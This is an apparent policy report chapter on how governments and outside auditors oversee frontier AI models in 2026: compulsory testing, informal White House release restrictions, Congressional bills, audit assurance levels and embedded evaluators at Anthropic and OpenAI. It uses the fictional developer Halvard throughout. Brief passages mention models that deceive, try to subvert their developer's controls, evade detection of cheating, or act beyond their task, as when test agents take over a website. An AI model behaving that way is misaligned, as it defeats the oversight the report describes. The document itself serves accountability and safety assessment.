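Governments can examine a model before release without having the power to block the release. American companies have had voluntary arrangements of this kind with CAISI. OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory for the most capable models before public release. Testers would assess what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and what risk remains with those safeguards in place.

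CAISI could recommend changes, but it could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain its response to them. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. New versions would need another evaluation only if they crossed a defined threshold.

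This falls well short of what Altman asked for in 2023, when he described an agency that could take away a company's licence. OpenAI's stated reason for going slowly is that CAISI first needs permanent legal status, money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. It thinks even compulsory testing should wait until the centre can do it well. The blueprint would let CAISI take on more duties later. It also calls for enforceable penalties when companies break their safety obligations, so a developer that released a badly protected model might still be penalised afterwards.

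The blueprint says that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that private companies should not decide alone. But the company would still make the final decision about releasing any particular model. If CAISI found that Petrel 3 could help a beginner make a nerve agent, Halvard could publish a suitably vague version of the finding, explain why it considered the risk manageable, and release the model. Most companies wouldn't dare do this, but a law has to account for a company that would, perhaps because it was running out of money.

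The deadline would also change companies' incentives to support the testers. Under a licensing law, an understaffed regulator delays products, so companies have a reason to ask Congress to increase its budget. Under OpenAI's rule, models would be released untested if CAISI lacked staff, so a company that disliked testing could benefit from CAISI being underfunded. American drug law once had a weaker version of this problem. The 1938 act gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

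A government can put some force behind a test without creating a licence. OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised evaluation, so a developer that skipped the evaluation would lose some large customers. ARI proposes an emergency power that would let senior officials halt the development, internal use or release of a model, or recall it from service. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

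| | Licence (*Certified Safe*) | Compulsory testing (OpenAI) | Emergency halt (ARI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to make the case? | The developer, that the model is safe | Nobody, though the developer must answer the findings | The government, that harm is present or imminent |
| What if officials run out of time? | The developer can't release the model | The developer can release it | The order lapses |
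| What if tests find a serious danger? | Officials refuse, or impose conditions | The developer decides | Officials can stop the model and go to court |

The emergency power addresses the concern about a reckless company without affecting ordinary releases. But it works only if officials learn of the danger in time, so testing has to come first. The standard of proof might also be too demanding. A model that could help someone make a weapon next year poses a severe risk but not an imminent one, and a judge might rule on that basis.

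### The executive order of June 2026

On the day OpenAI published its blueprint, President Trump signed an executive order on the same subject. Earlier drafts had given the government 90 days with a model before release, and the White House postponed the signing, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The final version, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30 days.

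The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified benchmarks. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and the developer and the government can choose those partners together.

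These benchmarks measure only advanced cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but alarmingly good at virology might never qualify, in which case its developer would not be invited to submit it. CAISI doesn't appear in the text, although the Commerce Department has a consulting role through the standards institute that houses CAISI.

The order rules out reading its framework as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Developers may decline to take part, so on paper it is weaker than OpenAI's proposal. But another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and one of those powers turned out to be very important.

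### Do officials already hold back models?

ARI claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Its blueprint gives no evidence for this, but the events of the summer provide quite a lot.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, a week after the order, and the model was offline by Friday. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, attributes this to a private "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Such a letter tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and this one restricted foreign access to the model. The trigger was apparently a concern about jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

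The restriction on foreigners shut the model down for Americans too. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 offline to comply. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed unavailable. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis.

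The same day, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It didn't name the customers, who numbered about 20. OpenAI had judged that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold, and said this sort of approval process should not become the long-term default. Altman had told staff in a memo that officials were approving access customer by customer, NBC Palm Springs reports.

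In July, the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice AI companies had previously made. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases.

The denial may be legally accurate, because the executive order creates no approval requirement, but it is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI and Anthropic announced in June. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, described the arrangement as a system of soft compliance in which companies take part voluntarily but have no room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. The companies' experience with export controls would make that easy to believe.

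ARI is also right about the criteria. On 4 August the White House showed its finished framework to more than a dozen companies but told them the document would not be published. The threshold for coverage is also secret. More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the public still couldn't read the framework. Five Democratic senators had asked the White House to explain how it evaluates models and why it had restricted Anthropic's.

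"Regularly preventing" slightly overstates the public record. The best-documented cases are OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in June. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was delayed, with a period of restricted access before its release, and the government acted on Anthropic's model after it was released. It is more accurate to say that the administration has delayed, narrowed and reversed releases, and that companies now have to take into account that it may do so again.

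The United States has therefore had something like licensing, but without most of what makes licensing tolerable. Halvard would not know which test Petrel 3 had to pass, couldn't count on written reasons, and might learn of the decision only after launch. Representative Lori Trahan, co-author of the bipartisan House draft, complained that officials were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Small developers have the most to fear from such a system, because a chief executive's phone call to officials may influence a decision more than experimental results do.

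The voluntary tests also don't cover open-weight releases, for which asking permission beforehand makes the most sense. Government advisers told the companies in August that these models would be exempt for the time being.

Secret arrangements can also reduce the number of people who examine a model. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's government testers until it had made sure American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It makes some sense for a government to patch its own country's computers before sharing a powerful hacking tool. But the British testing institute had recently warned of deception and autonomous attacks by leading models, and delaying its work removes a second opinion when it would be most useful.

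### Congress and the power to block

Several members of Congress want to replace this with a law. In mid-September, Stan reported that Senate negotiators were considering a power to block unsafe models. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they also discussed a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A duty of care lets the company decide which precautions to take. This suits a field without agreed standards, but gives a developer little idea in advance of what will satisfy the secretary.

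By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the November election. That day a Republican objection blocked a bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, to make government review of advanced models mandatory. Warner promised to keep trying, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. One senator can stop a bill that its sponsor tries to pass without a recorded vote, so the objection is weak evidence of how many senators would support mandatory review.

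A week later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The proposals have since become tougher. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under consideration in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

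Of the three bills, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is fully a licensing bill. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House.

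The companies disagree. Anthropic supports mandatory testing and a government power to block high-risk models, according to 高, while Google prefers voluntary audits verified by an independent body that industry supports and the government supervises. OpenAI supports the testing but not the power to block models. Anthropic took its position just after losing two models to such a power. It may want the power to rest on a statute with published standards rather than an export-control letter.

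### What a review can and can't foresee

A good review can give much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If testers get Petrel 3 to write working attack software, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, they won't know whether the model lacks the ability or they didn't ask in the right way.

Safeguards are a little easier to put numbers on. Imagine that testers make 10,000 independent attempts to get past Petrel 3's filters and none succeeds. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes at all is

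(1 − *p*)^10,000,

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below that. If the public makes a million such attempts in the following year, as many as 300 could still succeed. Even this assumes that real attackers are no better than the testers. In practice they have more time, and they share what works.

A test also covers only what somebody thought to measure. In 1937 an American company checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance before shipping it. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The benchmarks in the June order could also miss the next serious danger if it has nothing to do with hacking.

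Some dangers arise only after testing. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might carry unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and gave this as a reason for releasing it in phases. In a 30-day review, testers can try only a few of the thousands of combinations that customers will try. A licence, like a registry entry, can also go out of date as the developer changes the model.

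For this reason the conditions attached to a licence may do more good than the initial decision. A regulator could approve Petrel 3 for a few hundred organisations, see how they used it, and then widen access. It would then have evidence from real use while few people could do damage. This wouldn't work with open weights, because nobody can control who uses a model once its weights are published, so a cautious regulator would have to demand much more evidence at the start.

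## What can an audit see that a registry cannot?

An auditor can go into a company and check whether the developer is keeping the conditions of its licence and whether its registry entry is accurate. An official who only reads the registry has to take the developer's word for most of the entry.

Brundage and colleagues describe in detail how such audits could work for frontier AI. Auditors would judge a developer against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft and tampering, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

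### Looking at the whole company

An audit report can be accurate about the model it covers and still give readers the wrong idea of how safe the company is. Suppose an auditor tests the public version of Petrel 2, the invented model from Halvard Labs, and finds it well protected. Meanwhile, Halvard's engineers use a version without the filters, one large customer has a copy with looser rules, and the weights are stored in a badly guarded system.

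Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", and they want auditors to avoid it by examining the company's models, hardware and decision-making together. Auditors would examine unreleased versions and internal tools as well as the main product. They would also check the software around each model, since a developer can make the same model more dangerous by connecting it to a new tool or relaxing a filter.

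The hardware can reveal work that the company hasn't mentioned. In its registry entry, Halvard reported a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second and a training total of 1.5 × 10^26 for Petrel 2. At 40% of capacity, the cluster performs

0.4 × 10^20 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 operations

in a year, so Petrel 2 accounts for about 12% of it. Most of the rest probably went on serving customers and running small experiments. But it would also have been enough for seven more models of the same size, and an official with only the registry entry couldn't tell the difference. An auditor could ask for the records of which team used the chips and for what. If Halvard couldn't produce them, either it doesn't know what its own staff are doing or it would rather not say.

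Decision-making is the hardest of the three to record on a form. Auditors would want to know who can approve a release, who can overrule the safety team, and what pressure people were under when they wrote the documents in the file. They would learn much of this from interviews. According to Halvard's entry, staff review flags of suspected misuse every day. An auditor could ask for last month's reviews and ask the reviewers what happens on busy days.

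This kind of access matters most for internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in this conclusion because it now does this sort of work inside companies. But the argument is sound, since the attack happened during an internal test.

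### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary widely in rigor. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence to place in an audit's result.

| Level | Duration | What the auditors can see | What they could still miss | Feasible when? (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; some key staff | Gaps between paperwork and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Now |
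| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Partial access to the insides of the main systems; samples of training logs; records of compute use, decisions and past incidents; staff from many teams | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data and safety discussions, with authority to examine anything | Elaborate deception, such as tampered monitoring software or chips | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
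| 4: very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, tests of the chips themselves and inspections at short notice | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Audits at the first two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, while those at the upper two should also catch lies. At level 1, an auditor might test a system for three weeks and find no sign that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This result reveals very little about the company. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model being audited is the one customers get. This would catch a developer that ran a test five times and reported only the best result, which a registry entry would never show.

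At Level 3, the auditors stay for years and follow major decisions as the company makes them. Level 4 is based partly on arms control. Several teams with no ties to one another would check each other's work, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for revealing hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need something like Level 4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

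They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, based the review on unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that large investments would begin soon. The outside assessments that companies have allowed since then fall far short of level 3, so only the first two levels look realistic for now.

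Cost is unlikely to keep large companies from being audited. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. The state laws treat a developer as large at $500 million in revenue, and a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of that. Most developers worry more about letting outsiders see their secrets. Auditors could work on company premises and company computers, as some already do, or the developer could show its most sensitive files to only one or two of the auditors.

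### One claim at three depths

Halvard reports in its registry entry that 40 employees can access its encrypted weights, but an official has no way to count them.

In a level 1 audit, a small team spends a few weeks on Petrel 2. Halvard gives the team a signed statement about its security, a copy of its security policy and a list of key staff to interview. If the policy requires Halvard to review every three months who has access, but the last review on file is 14 months old, the auditors would probably notice and could report that the company's own documents don't support its claim. If the paperwork were in order, they could report only that they had found no obvious contradiction, and they would still be taking Halvard's word for the number 40.

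A level 2 audit lasts months and would include a security specialist. The auditors can ask about past break-ins, talk to the engineers who manage the storage system, and take samples from its records. Suppose Halvard has 2,000 records of a person or program receiving access to the weights, and the auditors check 60 at random. If 5% of the records are improper, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about

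0.95^60 ≈ 0.05,

so the auditors will almost certainly find the problem. If only one of the 2,000 is improper, say a former contractor's account that nobody closed, their chance of finding it is 60 ÷ 2,000, or 3%. Sampling is a good way to detect general sloppiness and a poor way to detect a single hole, which is all a thief needs.

The auditors might also find that the claim is true but leaves out something important. Perhaps only 40 employees can open the files, but so can 300 automated programs, including AI agents that write Halvard's code. The registry form has no question about programs. Auditors can look around the company and follow up on what seems odd, so they don't depend on the form's designers having thought of the right question.

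Even this wouldn't prove that the weights are secure. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an employee taking them out of a data centre on a USB stick, a small act that any auditor would find very hard to rule out.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access its employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, on more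 restricted terms.

METR published its first report from this closer access on 5 November, on how far AI has sped up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The investigation resembles a level 2 audit in length and access, but it covered only one question, so it gives no assurance about other matters, such as the security of Anthropic's weights.

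The episode shows what access to private documents adds. In August, Anthropic had stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which METR read. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was not false, so if a registry had asked for the figure, "less than two" would have been an acceptable answer, and the registry would not have learned how uncertain the estimate was.

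The public still saw little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

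*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. The last point is the most damaging, because Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside banks, and a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR's openness about the redactions is some evidence that it doesn't simply repeat what Anthropic wants, but it can stay only as long as Anthropic lets it.

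### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman made a similar promise of employee-like access in September, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out. OpenAI then set the terms itself. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for assessors to work to, including time to fix any problems before findings are published. OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

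| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
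| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, a team the same size as METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December, with staff OpenAI has to approve. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will say publicly what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

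Much of the reason for having an assessor inside the company is to study models that a registry tied to public release would miss. Under these terms, Transluce can examine at least one such model but can't tell the public what it finds. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the terms do not name any government office that would receive it.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports other complaints. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which an employee with something awkward to report is unlikely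 to want. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, because Transluce itself rejects the comparison with employees. However, OpenAI set up the programme voluntarily, and it is not allowed to demand redactions from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavourable.

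### The White House accord

OpenAI has said its programme meets a different promise, made to the US government. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) lists what they agreed.

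| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check that it is complying |

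Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadlines are also in an odd order, since a company has to hire an auditor a month before it has standards to audit. Those standards will be internal, so each company can decide how much its auditor will expect of it.

The phrase "auditors or evaluators" also lets companies choose which kind of reviewer to hire. A firm that tests a model for dangerous abilities is an evaluator, but it might never ask how the company makes decisions or who can copy the weights. A company could hire such a firm for three weeks and reasonably claim to have kept its word. The accord's main value may be that it gets all six companies to admit an outside reviewer, including some that have shown less interest in outside scrutiny than Anthropic has. An administration that wanted more could use the next set of deadlines to ask for a published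 report at level 1.

### Who pays the auditor

In most industries the company under examination chooses and pays its own auditor. This gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy, and accountants who depended on a few large clients have missed some famous frauds. Brundage and colleagues would forbid fees that depend on the result, but they accept that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still worry about losing next year's contract.

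Other professions limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of annual fees. These limits would be awkward for auditors of frontier AI developers because there are so few developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that the United States has only five to ten. An auditor that worked only for them would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. The auditor would have to take on other work, or the limit would have to be higher.

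The shortage of experts also creates conflicts of interest. Many of the people who understand frontier models used to work for the companies that build them and still own shares. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, require the rest of the team to disclose theirs, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and AI companies. An AI company may also want to buy an auditor. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but an auditor that a client might one day buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that client.

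METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models. This avoids the problem of fees, but METR still depends on the companies for access, which may be worth more to a research organisation than a fee. Donations also seem unlikely to pay for regular audits of every frontier developer.

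Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the company to pay for audits at level 3 and above, and they call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. New York and Illinois have already created one possible mechanism by dividing the cost of their filing offices among the large developers. A state could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. The companies would still bear the cost, but none could reward or punish a particular auditor.

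### Standards, and an overseer for auditors

The assurance levels describe how thoroughly an auditor has looked and set no standard for how well a company has to behave. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulations contain few substantive standards, since most require a company to have a safety policy but specify little of its content. A company with a weak policy could therefore pass an audit like Illinois's every year.

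Standards for how evaluators work are a little more developed. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* follows AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard that a group of evaluators wrote. Among other things, AEF-1 covers disclosing conflicts of interest and reporting limits on access. These rules help a reader judge the evaluator, but even a perfectly conducted evaluation may lack a definite standard to compare the company with.

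Brundage and colleagues warn that under detailed standards, companies will work towards whatever the auditor measures, and a checklist that takes years to revise will fall behind models that change in months. They would therefore keep the goals fixed and let the methods change.

They also want a body to oversee the auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that inspects the firms auditing American public companies. An equivalent for AI would accredit auditors, set standards for their work, and fine them or withdraw their credentials if they did poor work. The government would approve its standards, but the body could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. To keep either industry from capturing it, many of its board members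 would come from outside both AI and auditing.

The overseer could test an auditor by sending a second team with the same access to see whether it reached the same conclusion. This would be expensive, but a few surprise repeats each year might be enough to keep auditors careful. Withdrawing an auditor's credentials would be harder in practice. If only three or four firms can audit a frontier developer, the overseer would know that disqualifying one could leave several developers without an auditor.

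A developer could also sue its auditor if its share price fell after a bad report, and auditors are usually much smaller than their clients. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They want this protection to be narrow, so that people harmed by a model can still hold either the developer or the auditor liable.

### Findings that expire

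Audit findings can go out of date faster than registry entries because they depend on more details. Suppose an auditor approves Petrel 2's safeguards in March, and in April Halvard lets the model browse the web and run programs. Customers still rely on the report on Halvard's website, but it describes the model before these changes. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

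Auditors would check each part of a company about as often as it changes. They might review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and look at training runs, releases and serious incidents as they occur. Software would watch for changes in settings and in the model's behaviour. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the filters in use, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changed.

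Nobody has agreed on how much a model has to change before its audit is no longer valid. Developers that update their models weekly would never hold a valid audit if every adjustment counted, but auditors who looked only at large changes would miss cases like the small round of fine-tuning on insecure code that led a model to recommend hitmen. A regulator could start with a short list of changes that always reopen an audit, such as new tools, weaker filters and new groups of users, and add other kinds of changes after they lead to incidents.

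For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR planned to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone had released a model. This suits internal use much better than an audit before each release, because METR would still assess a company that kept its best model to itself for a year.

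### Private regulators with a government licence

Some proposals would give an outside organisation more power than an auditor has. Hadfield's 2026 paper on legal infrastructure describes "regulatory markets", an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would license private regulators and leave them to regulate the developers.

Under such a scheme, the government sets a target, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. Companies and nonprofits apply for licences as regulators by showing that their methods can meet the target. Every developer has to choose a licensed regulator, pay it and obey its rules. The government checks the regulators' results and can withdraw their licences. An auditor who found that 300 programs could read Halvard's weights would record the problem, but a private regulator could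 order Halvard to fix it.

Brundage and colleagues mention proposals in which governments set a level of risk and private bodies work out how to stay below it, but they don't endorse any of them. The attraction of these proposals is speed, since a private regulator could pay for expertise and change its rules in weeks. Regulators competing for clients would also have a reason to find cheaper ways of achieving the same safety, and officials would have to write only one target instead of hundreds of technical requirements.

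Competition could just as easily reward leniency, since developers would be choosing who regulates them. The scheme relies on the government to notice when a regulator's results are poor, and for catastrophes this is very difficult. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and another's have a 0.1% chance. The chance that ten years pass without a disaster is

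0.99^10 ≈ 90% for the first, and 0.999^10 ≈ 99% for the second.

The first regulator is ten times worse, but after a decade the two will most likely have identical records. So officials would have to inspect how the regulators work, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to let them do without. Regulatory markets look more promising for common and measurable harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, because officials could tell from a year's figures which regulator was doing better.

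Some proposals would also protect developers from certain lawsuits if they accept private oversight. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad legal protection in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off.

### Developers that nobody audits

An audit produces no information about a company that refuses one. Most outside assessment so far has been voluntary and involved a few developers. Brundage and colleagues note that it is much rarer in China. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six companies that signed the White House accord. The framework of assurance levels is meant for models whose weights stay private, so only part of it applies to open-weight developers.

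Brundage and colleagues hope that customers and insurers will push more companies to accept audits, and they want governments to require an audit before buying AI for uses such as health and defence. These pressures would have little effect on a developer with nothing to sell. They give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which hasn't prioritised products for outside customers. Only a legal duty to be audited would work on such a company, and lawmakers would need to know that it exists and is close to the frontier.

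A registry would help here if its threshold covered the right companies and they filed. Officials could compare the list of registered developers with the list of audited ones and see who had not been audited. If the registry also recorded each audit's date, level and conditions, a hospital choosing a model could check whether anyone had audited it and whether the finding still held. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar, a public tracker showing each company's policies, lead auditor and latest results.

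A good entry would also save an auditor time. Halvard would have committed itself to figures for Petrel 2's size, compute and test results before the auditor arrived, and couldn't adjust them after seeing what the auditor was looking for. The auditor could then make the independent assessment of compute that McKernon and colleagues mention but assign to nobody. The auditor could also compare the entry with Halvard's own list of models to see whether Halvard had left any out.

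But a registry is only a convenience when auditors already know of a company and it gives them access. METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks without one, and a level 2 team could reconstruct Halvard's list of models from its compute records and release decisions. A government that wants to audit every frontier developer, including unwilling ones, needs a list of them, but a register of companies like New York's would be enough.

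## What do incident reports and compute records add?

Registries, licences and audits start with developers that officials already know about, and rely on what those developers show them. Governments can also get information from other sources. A hospital can report that a model gave dangerous advice, even if the developer hasn't noticed. A cloud company can disclose that a customer is renting enough chips to train a frontier model, even if the customer has never registered one. Employees can report what their company left out of its filings.

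### From a report to a pattern

In November 2025, the European Commission published a form for developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, explains that a developer can send an initial report, note what it doesn't know yet and fill the gaps later. Filing doesn't count as admitting wrongdoing. Both features should help because the best time to report is early, when a company knows little and its lawyers would rather wait.

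California requires less information. Developers file reports confidentially with the state's Office of Emergency Services, following instructions on the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. They must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies for reporting, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The statute doesn't require the model's name or version.

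Someone then has to sort the reports. An official would first want to know whether the harm is continuing and whether other people use the same model. In their 2023 policy brief, Guha and colleagues suggest that the office receiving reports could pass each one to whichever agency already covers the subject, and keep track of those that no agency covers. A report of a wrong diagnosis would go to the FDA. A report that a company's test agents had taken over a stranger's website might have no obvious agency to go to, which would be useful for legislators to know. Guha and colleagues like incident reporting partly because it takes relatively little money or technical staff to set up.

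Incident reports are more valuable when officials can tell which ones concern the same model. One wrong answer could be bad luck, but several similar ones from the same model suggest a fault.

### Five reports and no common name

Suppose an office receives these reports in May. All of them are invented, and Petrel 2 is the same fictional model as before.

| Date | Who reports | Name given for the system | What went wrong |
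|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | A hospital | CareDesk 3.1 | Gave a dose in milligrams instead of micrograms |
| 6 May | A pharmacy chain | RxHelper | Gave a dose in milligrams instead of micrograms |
| 9 May | A vet | "The Petrel app" | Recommended 1,000 times the right dose for a dog |
| 12 May | A nursing home, about an error in February | Petrel | Misread the units on a prescription |
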